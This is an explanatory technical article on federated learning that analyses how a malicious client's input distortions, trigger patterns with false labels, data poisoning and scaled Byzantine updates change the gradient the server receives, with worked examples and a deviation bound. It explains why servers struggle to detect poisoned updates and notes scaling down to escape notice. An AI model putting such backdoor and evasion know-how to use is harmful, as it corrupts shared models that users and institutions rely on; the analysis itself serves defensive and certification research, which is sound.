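# How a malicious federated-learning client's input distortions change the gradient it uploads

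## Federated learning and what a malicious client controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices or inside many separate organisations. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to the shared model and sends that change, a list of numbers, to a central server. The server averages the lists, adjusts the model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, and one of their motives was privacy, since photos and typed messages never leave the device. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank among the users of federated learning.

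The same arrangement prevents the server from checking what a client trained on. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) simulates ten clients that hold hand-drawn sketches in ten categories, such as circles, stars and clouds, and jointly train the last layer of an image classifier. In one run, three of the ten clients are malicious. They add a small fixed pattern of pixels to a fifth of their eligible sketches and give those sketches a false label, then follow the server's instructions for training and uploading. The aim is a backdoored model, which works normally until an image carries the pattern. Each malicious client sends the server 12,810 numbers, one for each parameter of the layer. These numbers include no pixels, but the pattern affects them because the client computed them from the altered sketches.

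### One round of training

The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, collected in one vector. A training example is an input $x$ with its label $y$. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the model predicts $y$ from $x$. Its derivative with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)$, is the *per-example gradient*. This vector has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that increases the loss on that example fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

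The derivative is with respect to $\theta$, but its value also depends on the input $x$. A malicious client can therefore change the gradient by changing $x$, even when $\theta$ stays the same.

A client $k$ with $n_k$ examples has the *averaged gradient*

$$g_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

McMahan and colleagues describe two versions of a round. In the simpler one, FedSGD (for federated stochastic gradient descent), the server picks the clients for round $t$ and sends them the current parameters $\theta_t$. Each client computes $g_k(\theta_t)$ and uploads it. The server then takes one step,

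$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, g_k(\theta_t),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples that all the participating clients hold together and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The weight $n_k/N$ gives a client influence in proportion to its data. With these weights the sum equals the gradient that the server would have computed had it pooled everyone's examples in one place. The sketch collections run from 1,015 to 1,890 drawings out of 13,675, so a single client there carries between about 7 and 14 per cent of the weight. In a system with thousands of phones per round the share is tiny.

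Phones have slow and intermittent connections, and FedSGD needs a great many rounds. The second version, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, therefore has each client do more work between uploads. The client copies $\theta_t$ and takes several steps of its own, say $\tau$ of them, each on a small batch of its examples:

$$\theta_k^{s+1} = \theta_k^{s} - \eta\, g_k^{s}(\theta_k^{s}), \qquad \theta_k^{0} = \theta_t, \qquad s = 0, \dots, \tau-1.$$

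Here $g_k^s$ is the averaged gradient over the batch that the client uses at step $s$. The client then uploads the change in its model, $u_k = \theta_k^{\tau} - \theta_t$, or the new model itself, which comes to the same thing because the server knows $\theta_t$. The server adds the weighted average of the changes to the global model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, u_k.$$

Shejwalkar and colleagues also include a server learning rate that multiplies the aggregated change. The number of local steps depends on the batch size and on how many passes the client makes over its data. In the sketch experiment, clients make one pass per round in batches of 128, so a client with an average amount of data takes about ten steps.

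If the client takes a single plain step on all its data, then $u_k = -\eta\, g_k(\theta_t)$. The two versions coincide, and the server can recover the gradient by dividing the upload by $-\eta$. With more steps it cannot. The upload becomes

$$u_k = -\eta \sum_{s=0}^{\tau-1} g_k^{s}(\theta_k^{s}),$$

a sum of gradients taken at different points, where each point depends on the gradients before it. Perifanis and Pavlidis warn of this, and add that momentum or an adaptive optimiser (a rule that rescales each step from the history of earlier ones) breaks the equality too. Under FedAvg, then, a doctored sketch acts along two routes. It changes the gradient of the batch in which it occurs, and it shifts the parameters at which the client computes every later gradient, including the gradients of sketches that nobody touched. To speak of "the gradient a client uploads" is exact for FedSGD and shorthand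 for FedAvg.

### What counts as a small distortion

The *input distortion* $\delta$ is the difference between the correct training input and the version the malicious client uses. We measure the size of a distortion with a norm, which assigns a single number to a vector $v$. The two norms that matter most here are the Euclidean norm, $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}$, which is ordinary length, and the maximum norm, $\|v\|_\infty = \max_j |v_j|$, which for a distortion is the largest change to any one entry of the input.

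One distortion can cover less of an image than another and still be larger in both maximum norm and Euclidean norm. Suppose a sketch has 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a maximum norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 0.28, and nobody would notice the change. Painting a white square of three by three pixels in a black corner changes only nine pixels, but it gives a maximum norm of 1, the largest possible, and a Euclidean norm of 3.

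The measured size of a distortion can also depend on the stage of processing. The classifier in the sketch experiment takes inputs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, so the client enlarges each drawing before training. After enlargement, the same faint brightening still has a maximum norm of 0.01, but its Euclidean norm has grown to about 3.9. A claim about distortions "of size at most $\varepsilon$" is therefore ambiguous without the norm and the stage of processing.

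The same two norms apply to gradients and updates, which are also just vectors, though usually far longer ones than here.

### Altering data, within a budget or without one

In *data poisoning* the client alters its data and otherwise behaves. How much it may alter varies from one analysis to the next, and Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, draw the line that matters most. Under *bounded alteration* the client may change up to $q$ of its $n$ examples, each input by at most $\varepsilon$ in a chosen norm and each label by at most $\nu$:

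$$\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|\tilde{y}_i - y_i\| \le \nu .$$

The tilde marks the altered version, and $q/n$ is the *poisoned fraction*. Under *unbounded alteration*, the client may replace $q$ examples and their labels with anything, and the new examples need not resemble the old.

In classification, a label cannot change by a small amount. If a label is a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, moving an example to any other class changes the vector by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2}$, so a label budget below that rules out changing classes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls such a restriction a "label limit", and attacks that respect it are called clean-label poisoning. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a setting where it would apply, in which a certification process guarantees the labels and any change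 to the inputs has to be imperceptible. The malicious clients in the sketch experiment face no such limit. Their pattern alone would fit a modest Euclidean budget, but they also use false labels, so an analysis that covers only distorted inputs does not apply to them.

An adversary can poison up to all of a client's data. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) separates clients whose whole dataset an adversary can corrupt from clients with only a corruptible portion. The second case need not involve a malicious client, since an outsider may have added bad examples to an honest client's data.

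Definitions also differ on when the data is corrupted. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks*, have the corruption happen before training begins. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, allows for a client that takes part repeatedly and changes its data as training goes on. The timing matters because the server sends every participant the current $\theta_t$, so a client can measure exactly how the model responds to an input before deciding how to distort it.

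The data-poisoning client does not change the rest of the round. It starts from the parameters the server sent. It uses the prescribed loss, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, computes each gradient correctly, reports its true number of examples and uploads the result. Sosnin and colleagues make much the same assumptions in their analysis, and also assume that the examples come in the same order with and without the alteration, which allows a step-by-step comparison of the two training runs.

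The count $n_k$ is hard to classify because a client can inflate it either by adding examples or by misreporting it. The replacement model of Sosnin and colleagues swaps examples one for one, so $n_k$ stays the same. NIST's definition of data poisoning also covers inserting new examples. A client that adds fabricated examples has a larger $n_k$, and so a larger weight in the average, but it has still only changed its data. If it leaves its data alone and reports a larger count, it has broken the protocol.

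### Uploading any vector at all

A *Byzantine* client can send the server any vector with one entry per model parameter. Security papers often call this capability model poisoning. The word "Byzantine" comes from the theory of distributed computing, where it describes a faulty machine that can produce arbitrary output. Boudou and colleagues contrast a Byzantine client with a data-poisoning client, which uploads a gradient computed on corrupted data. They also assume that Byzantine clients know everything that passes between the server and the honest clients, a worst case that is unrealistic for a client such as a phone.

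A Byzantine client can upload any gradient, including any that altered data could produce. Data poisoning is therefore at most as powerful as a Byzantine attack, and a defence that holds against every Byzantine upload also holds against altered data.

Forging updates and poisoning data require different kinds of access. A Byzantine client's operator has to get inside the training software or the channel to the server. Data poisoning only requires influence over what the device collects, as *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out, and can happen without a deliberate adversary. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) adds that people without expertise can do it. More clients can therefore probably poison their data than forge their updates.

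Many published attacks use both powers at once, most commonly by scaling the poisoned update. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sets out to defend against an attack in which the malicious client adds a distortion to $q$ of its $n$ examples and trains on the result. This is data poisoning, but the client also multiplies its update by a factor $\gamma$ before uploading, so the server receives $\gamma u_k$ instead of $u_k$.

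Scaling an update is separate from distorting the input. A distortion changes $x$, which changes the gradient of the loss and therefore the update. Scaling multiplies the finished update by a chosen factor, whatever examples produced it. A client with clean sketches could multiply its update by ten, which would make it a Byzantine client even though it had distorted nothing. *FLAME* (2021), a paper on backdoor defences, lists scaling under model poisoning, including scaling *down* to escape notice. Altered data may also yield a longer update than clean data would, but that still counts as data poisoning because the extra length came from training. When an experiment reports success with scaled updates, the altered images alone cannot be credited for it.

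### Why the server has nothing to compare with

In FedSGD, the *gradient deviation* is the averaged gradient on a client's altered data minus the averaged gradient on its clean data, at the same parameters. A server that suspects a client cannot calculate this deviation from the upload, because the client never computed the clean gradient. The server cannot compute it either, since it has neither the altered sketches nor the originals. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* observes that, for the same reason, the usual remedy of filtering suspicious examples out of the training set does not carry over directly.

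A client's earlier uploads are a poor baseline for judging its current one. The model has changed since the last round, so even an honest client with unchanged data would now send something different, and under FedAvg the random choice of batches adds further variation. In a population of hundreds of millions of phones, the server may never receive two uploads from the same phone.

That leaves the other clients, and they disagree with one another for innocent reasons. Each client's data reflect one user or one institution. Suns make up 35 per cent of one client's drawings in the sketch experiment, smiley faces 39 per cent of another's, and several clients have only 20 examples of some classes. Their gradients differ accordingly. This is *client heterogeneity*, and Farhadkhani and colleagues measure it by the average squared distance of the honest clients' gradients from their common mean,

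$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H} \big\| g_k(\theta) - \bar g(\theta) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients and $\bar g$ the mean of their gradients. If all honest clients had identical data the quantity would be zero, and under FedSGD any departure from the crowd would give a client away. With real users it is well above zero, and an unusual vector may come from a doctored collection or from someone who draws a great many suns. Servers do have defences, which restrict or reweight the uploads, but these too have to work without the clean gradient.

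Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy by showing the server only the combined update of all the clients in a round. The server therefore cannot compare one client's update with another's.

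## How distorting one input changes one example's gradient

The simplest case has one training example, one distortion and parameters $\theta$ that stay put. The client replaces the input $x$ with $x+\delta$, leaves the label alone, and so changes the per-example gradient by

$$\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y) - \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The length of $\delta$ is a poor predictor of the length of this difference. Depending on the model and the direction of the distortion, the same $\|\delta\|$ can leave the gradient unchanged or make it unrelated to the original.

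### Error times input

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get $z = Wa$, applies a simple function to each entry of $z$, and passes the result on. In the first layer, $a$ is the network's input $x$.

Raising the single weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount raises $z_i$ by $a_j$ times that amount and leaves the other entries of $z$ alone. If $e_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$, the chain rule gives $e_i a_j$ as the derivative with respect to the weight. For the whole matrix,

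$$\nabla_W \ell = e\,a^\top .$$

The vector $e$ is the layer's *error signal*. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) summarizes the rule as "gradient = error × input". Each example contributes one such product to a batch average, as *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) sets out. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) gives the squared norm of a single product as $\|e\|^2\|a\|^2$.

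A distortion changes both factors. It changes $a$ directly in the first layer and through the earlier layers everywhere else. It also changes the prediction, from which training software computes the error signal $e$ at the output. The software then works backwards, multiplying at each layer by the weights and by the slope of that layer's function at the current $z$. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on attacks against models whose layers sit on different machines, explains that altering what one layer passes forward affects the forward computation of every later layer and the backward computation of all layers, whereas altering a backward signal affects only the layers before it.

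With a tilde for the values on the altered input, the change in a layer's gradient splits exactly into three terms:

$$\tilde e\,\tilde a^\top - e\,a^\top = e(\tilde a - a)^\top + (\tilde e - e)\,a^\top + (\tilde e - e)(\tilde a - a)^\top .$$

The first term is the change in the input times the old error, and the second is the change in the error times the old input. The third is the product of the two changes, which is negligible when both are small. Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each $z_i$. Its gradient is just $e_i$, so a distortion can change it only through the error.

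Where a pixel is zero, every first-layer weight attached to it has a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the error. Painting a white square in a black corner can therefore give those weights a nonzero gradient. In the sketch experiment, only the last layer trains, and $a$ is a list of features that the fixed earlier layers compute from the image. The pattern can alter the gradient only to the extent that it changes those features.

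### The first-order formula

For a small distortion of a smooth model, one matrix summarises the first two terms. Differentiate the loss once with respect to each parameter and once with respect to each entry of the input, and the change in the gradient is approximately

$$\big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)\big]\,\delta .$$

The bracket is the *mixed derivative*, with one row per parameter and one column per input entry. For a 784-pixel sketch and a model with 12,810 parameters, it has about ten million entries, but software can compute products with it without constructing the full matrix.

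The formula comes from work on a different question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to trace a model's predictions back to individual training examples. They took up influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that they credit to Cook and Weisberg (1980), and asked how the fully trained parameters $\hat\theta$ would move if one of $n$ training inputs changed from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Their answer is

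$$\hat\theta_{\text{altered}} - \hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\Big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\hat\theta; x+\delta, y) - \nabla_\theta \ell(\hat\theta; x, y)\Big),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. The difference in the large brackets is the one at issue here, and the mixed derivative enters when $\delta$ is small enough to replace that difference by its linear approximation.

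The matrix $H^{-1}$ accounts for how the other examples limit the change in the parameters. Its derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached the minimum. Neither assumption is needed for a client that uploads a gradient at the server's current $\theta_t$, because the client evaluates both gradients at $\theta_t$, which need not be a minimum.

### Logistic regression in full

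Binary logistic regression is small enough to check by hand. The model computes a score $w \cdot x$ and turns it into a probability $p = \sigma(w\cdot x)$ for class 1, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. (In this formula $e$ is the usual constant, 2.718.) The label $y$ is 0 or 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The gradient is again error times input:

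$$\nabla_w \ell = (p - y)\,x .$$

With $w = (1, 2)$, $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = 1$, the score is 1, so $p = 0.731$ and the error is $-0.269$. The gradient is $(-0.269, 0)$. Its second entry is zero because the second entry of $x$ is zero.

Now let $\delta = (0, -0.5)$. The altered input is $(1, -0.5)$ and its score is 0, so $p$ falls from 0.731 to 0.5. The error is now $-0.5$ and the gradient is $(-0.5, 0.25)$. The gradient has changed by $(-0.231, 0.25)$, which has length 0.340. This is larger than the clean gradient, which has length 0.269.

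For the first-order formula, differentiate $(p-y)x$ with respect to $x$. The product rule gives two terms,

$$\nabla_x\nabla_w \ell = (p-y)\,I + p(1-p)\,x\,w^\top ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the changed input at the old error and the second is the changed error at the old input. Multiplied by $\delta$, they contribute $(0, 0.134)$ and $(-0.197, 0)$. Together they predict a change of length 0.238, which is 30 per cent too small.

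Most of the gap comes from the interaction. The formula multiplies $\delta$ by the old error, $-0.269$, but the error on the altered input is $-0.5$, so the formula leaves out 0.116 in the second entry. A smaller part comes from the curvature of $\sigma$. The formula uses the slope at a score of 1, which is 0.197, but the curve steepens as the score falls to 0, and the error moves by 0.231. Both omissions are second-order, so they shrink quickly as the distortion gets smaller. A distortion ten times smaller, $(0, -0.05)$, changes the gradient by 0.0248, and the formula gives 0.0238.

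The sign of the distortion matters too, and the first-order formula misses this because it gives the same length for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. Altering the label makes for a further comparison:

| Alteration to the example | New gradient | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta = (0, -0.5)$ | $(-0.5,\ 0.25)$ | 0.340 |
| $\delta = (0, 0.5)$ | $(-0.119,\ -0.060)$ | 0.161 |
| Label flipped to 0 | $(0.731,\ 0)$ | 1 |
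| $\delta = (0, -0.5)$ and label flipped | $(0.5,\ -0.25)$ | 0.809 |
| $\delta = (0, 0.5)$ and label flipped | $(0.881,\ 0.440)$ | 1.231 |

Distorting the input in the opposite direction raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which shrinks the error, and the gradient changes less than half as much.

Flipping the label changes the gradient by exactly $\|x\|$, here 1. The model's prediction $p$ does not depend on the label, so flipping $y$ from 1 to 0 changes the factor $p - y$ from $p-1$ to $p$. The gradient therefore changes by $x$, whatever the weights. With more than two classes, the last layer's error is $P - Y$, where $P$ lists the predicted probabilities and $Y$ is the label vector. Changing the class moves $Y$ by a distance of $\sqrt 2$, which changes the last layer's gradient by $\sqrt 2\,\|a\|$.

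The effect of distorting an input depends on whether the label is also changed. The distortion that did more harm under the true label does less under the false one, because it moves the model's prediction towards the false label and so reduces the error. A client that combines a pattern with a false label, as the malicious clients in the sketch experiment do, may therefore change the gradient by a larger or smaller amount than the false label alone would.

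### When a single constant covers every distortion

Most theory about altered data needs a bound that holds for all distortions at once. The usual device is a *Lipschitz constant in the data*, a number $L$ such that

$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y) - \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)\| \le L\|\delta\| .$$

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) assume this condition in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, as one of four smoothness conditions on the loss. Bounds on a client's averaged gradient also start from this condition.

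In logistic regression, the constant $L$ exists as long as inputs and weights stay bounded. The two terms of the mixed derivative have norms of at most $|p-y| \le 1$ and $p(1-p)\|x\|\|w\| \le \|x\|\|w\|/4$, so $L = 1 + R\|w\|/4$ works for inputs no longer than $R$. In the worked example, $\|w\| = 2.24$ and the longest input between $x$ and $x+\delta$ has length 1.12. This gives $L = 1.63$ and limits the gradient's change to 0.81, well over twice the actual change. Such a loose bound is typical because $L$ has to cover the worst error, the worst slope and the worst direction together.

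For the multi-class version, Xie and colleagues derive $L = \sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$ when the weights have norm at most $\rho$ and the label stays the same. They differentiate $x^\top(P - Y)$ and find the same two terms. They also use $\|x\| \le 1$, which they associate with scaling every feature to between 0 and 1. That scaling does not guarantee a Euclidean norm of at most 1, because a 28 by 28 image with pixels in that range can have a norm of 28. For such images, the client would have to rescale the whole vector, or the constant would have to grow with the norm of the input.

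### Units that switch on and off

Most deep networks use the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs $\max(0, t)$. It passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ such units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m v_j \max(0,\ u_j \cdot x),$$

where the vector $u_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$ and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. With $d$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $f$, the gradients are

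$$\nabla_{v_j}\ell = d\,\max(0,\ u_j\cdot x), \qquad \nabla_{u_j}\ell = d\,v_j\,\mathbf 1[u_j\cdot x > 0]\;x .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. As the input crosses the boundary $u_j \cdot x = 0$, the output $f$, $d$ and the gradient for $v_j$ all change continuously, but the gradient for $u_j$ jumps from zero to $d\,v_j\,x$.

Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, analyzes a single unit $f = \max(0, wx + b)$ with loss $\tfrac12(f - y)^2$. The theorem fixes the data and varies the parameters, but the same formulas apply when the parameters are fixed and the data vary. Let $w = 1$, $b = -1$ and $y = 1$, so the unit is active for $x > 1$. The gradient with respect to $(w, b)$ is $(0, 0)$ for $x < 1$ and $(x-2)\,(x, 1)$ for $x > 1$, which is close to $(-1, -1)$ when $x$ is just above 1.

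Moving the input from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, but moving it from 0.999 to 1.001, a distortion 350 times smaller, changes the gradient by 1.41. That change is about 707 times the distortion, and for a step of two millionths across the same boundary it is about 707,000 times. Any proposed $L$ fails for a short enough step across the boundary, so this model's gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant in the data.

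Smoothing the corner of the ReLU restores a Lipschitz constant, but it may be too large to be useful. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit, partly because their guarantees require smoothness. But Katende also proves that, as smooth functions approach the ReLU, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient in the parameters must grow without limit, because the activation function's second derivative becomes concentrated near the corner. The same second derivative appears in the mixed derivative, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant in the data also grows without limit.

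Without a finite $L$, even a very small distortion is not guaranteed to have a proportionally small effect on the gradient. The jump still has a definite size, $|d|\,|v_j|\,\|x\|$, and in a wide network one unit may matter little. *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a network in which only the incoming weights are trained, every outgoing weight has size $1/\sqrt m$ and every input has length 1. In that network, the squared norm of the output's gradient equals the fraction of units that are active, so it never exceeds 1. Switching on one unit among 10,000 moves that gradient by 0.01, while a distortion that switches a quarter of the units and hardly changes $x$ would move it by 0.5.

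*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes how ReLU networks divide the input space into convex regions, within each of which the same units are active and the output is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. The first-order formula has its usual accuracy for a distortion that stays inside one region, but the mixed derivative contains no information about how far away the next boundary is.

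Li, Zhou and Yan (2026), in *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training*, give an example where a local derivative is badly misleading. They shift the starting parameters of a one-variable model slightly up or down, train it, and compare the final losses. In one of the two runs, a ReLU switches on one training step later than in the other. The derivative of the training run is calculated as if the same units stay active throughout, so it wrongly predicts which starting point gives the lower loss. Researchers use interval methods to get bounds that remain valid when units switch on or off. These methods enclose the gradient over a whole set of inputs instead of extrapolating from one.

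### Where the gradient hardly moves

When a unit is inactive, the gradient for its weights is zero. If the unit stays inactive on the distorted input, even a large distortion leaves that gradient unchanged, as happened in the step from 0.2 to 0.9.

A small distortion also changes the gradient very little when the model already fits the example confidently. If the logistic model's weights are changed to $w = (8, 2)$, the clean example has a score of 8 and the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9997, so the error is tiny. The distortion $(0, -0.5)$ still lowers the score by 1, but from 8 to 7 instead of from 1 to 0. The gradient changes by 0.0007, less than a four-hundredth of the earlier figure, whereas flipping the label still changes it by exactly 1. Late in training, small distortions of well-learned examples therefore have much less effect on the gradient than false labels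 do. A client that is not allowed to change labels would need a distortion large enough to make the model unsure. In this example, the second entry of $x$ would have to fall to $-4$ before the model gave both labels equal probability.

Deep networks behave similarly. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), a paper on choosing which examples to train on, argues that most of the variation in gradient length between examples comes from the error at the final layer, and uses that error to calculate an upper bound on the gradient's length. For a classifier, this error is $P - Y$, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the label.

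Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared average gradients on altered and clean pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They made the altered pictures by blending coats into 100 pictures of dresses and keeping the label "dress". The altered pictures gave longer gradients when a model trained from scratch on dresses and coats. The ratio of altered to clean gradient length was higher still when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because the clean gradients had shrunk. Since the altered and clean gradients came from different pictures, the comparison does not measure how much a given $\delta$ changes one picture's gradient. The result is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which almost all of the altered gradient is change once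 the clean gradient is close to zero.

### Text and other discrete inputs

All of this assumes that $x + \delta$ is a meaningful input for small $\delta$. This is true of images, where a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but not of text. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The numbering is arbitrary, so token 4,001 is no closer in meaning to token 4,002 than to token 17, and the difference between two tokens' numbers is not useful. Writing each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere does not help, because replacing any token with a different one then gives a $\delta$ of the same size, $\sqrt 2$.

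A language model first looks up each token in a table of *embeddings*, which are vectors of real numbers. When the client replaces one token with another, the distance between their embeddings can serve as $\|\delta\|$, and the layers above the table process the replacement just as an image model processes a changed patch. However, the client can only use distortions that produce the embedding of some token. If the table is trained too, the distances change from round to round, so a replacement that was within the budget in one round may exceed it in the next.

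A more serious difficulty arises when the clients also train the embedding table. Suppose that two tokens in a text classifier have identical embeddings, and the client replaces one with the other. The layers above the table receive the same numbers and produce the same error signal $e$. But the table's gradient is now in the second token's entry instead of the first's, so it changes by $\sqrt 2\,\|e\|$. Since the embedding distance is zero, no constant times that distance can bound this change. Embedding distance can therefore bound the change in the gradient for the layers above the table, or for the whole model if the clients keep the table fixed.

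In a transformer, the usual design for language models, replacing a token also affects more than its own position. A layer's weight gradient is a sum over all positions in the text, and each term is the error at a position times the input there (*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, 2024). Later layers mix information between positions, so one replaced token can change many terms of the sum.

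An analysis can also avoid measuring the distance between the original and altered inputs. Koh and Liang note that their formula holds for a change of any size if it uses the difference between the two gradients without the linear approximation, and they recommend this for text and labels. When there are too many possible replacements to search, the analysis can allow unbounded alteration and consider only how many examples are altered. In that case, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) has to clip each example's gradient, because nothing else limits the gradient's length.

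In models that learn to predict the next word, such as those in phone keyboards, each word in the training text is both an input for predicting later words and the label for the position before it. A client that swaps one word therefore changes an input and a label together. At the position before the swap, the gradient for the last layer moves by $\sqrt 2\,\|a\|$, however similar the two words are.

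## The bound on a client's averaged gradient

A client uploads an average over its examples, so a change to one example's gradient reaches the server diluted by all the others. Suppose that the client has $n$ examples, distorts the first $q$ of them, example $i$ by $\delta_i$, and leaves every label alone. Its gradient deviation $B$ is then

$$B = \frac1n\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{q}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=q+1}^{n}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)\Big] - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

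### The proof

The $n-q$ untouched examples contribute the same vectors to both averages, because both use the same parameters. Those terms cancel and leave

$$B = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{q}\Big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i) - \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)\Big).$$

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

$$\|B\| \le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big\|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i) - \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)\big\|.$$

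If the loss has a Lipschitz constant $L$ in the data, each term is at most $L\|\delta_i\|$, so

$$\|B\| \le \frac{L}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\|\delta_i\| .$$

When all the distortions have the same size $\|\delta\|$, this becomes

$$\|B\| \le \frac{q}{n}\,L\,\|\delta\| .$$

Xie and colleagues prove this inequality as a step toward a guarantee for a whole training run. Their printed proof merges the last two steps, bounding the length of the summed gradient changes by $L$ times the length of the summed distortions. This works in their setting because a malicious client adds the same $\delta$ to every example it alters, but it can fail when the distortions differ. In the logistic example, with $w=(1,2)$, $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$, suppose one copy of the example is distorted by $(0,-0.5)$ and another by $(0,0.5)$. The distortions sum to zero, so the bound would be zero, but the two gradient changes sum to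 $(-0.081, 0.190)$. The proof above avoids this by adding up the lengths of the distortions instead.

The version of the bound for unequal distortions often applies in practice, because a pattern that overwrites pixels produces a different $\delta_i$ for each image, depending on the pixels it replaces. This bound depends on the total size of the distortions, so it is the same for moving one example by 1 as for moving ten examples by 0.1 each. If each input may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the bound is at most $(q/n)L\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ limits the maximum norm instead, the bound is multiplied by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ for images of 784 pixels.

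If the client computes its gradient on a mini-batch, $q/n$ must be the altered share of that batch. Xie and colleagues assume a fixed number of altered examples in every batch, such as 5 out of 100 in their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The share varies if batches are drawn at random. If a client has altered a tenth of a large collection, a random batch of ten contains no altered examples about 35 per cent of the time and three or more about 7 per cent of the time. The expected value of $B$ over random batches is still the $B$ for the whole collection.

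### When the changes add up and when they cancel

Suppose a client holds 100 copies of the logistic example and distorts ten of them by $(0,-0.5)$. Each distorted copy's gradient changes by $(-0.231, 0.25)$, which has length 0.340. The ten changes are identical, so they don't cancel, and the averaged gradient changes by $B = (-0.0231, 0.025)$, which has length 0.034. The clean averaged gradient has length 0.269, so distorting a tenth of the data moves the average by about an eighth of its length.

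$L$ only has to bound the norm of the mixed derivative on the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, because the total change in the gradient is the integral of that derivative along the line. The norm is at most $|p-y| + p(1-p)\|x\|\|w\|$. Every factor that varies along the line is largest at $x+\delta$, where the error $|p-y|$ is 0.5, the slope $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 and $\|x\|\|w\| = 2.5$. This gives $L = 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125$ and a bound of $0.1 \times 1.125 \times 0.5 = 0.056$, about 1.65 times the true value. Using the constant 1.63, which covers every input of length up to 1.12, would give a bound of 0.081.

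None of that gap comes from averaging. The bound is just as loose for a single altered example.

The bound can hold with equality. For the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta - x\|^2$, which a client would use to estimate the mean of its data, the gradient is $\theta - x$. Distorting an input by $\delta$ therefore changes the gradient by $-\delta$, so $L = 1$. If all $q$ distortions are $\delta$, then $\|B\|$ equals the bound, $(q/n)\|\delta\|$. If half are $\delta$ and half are $-\delta$, the bound is the same but $B$ is zero.

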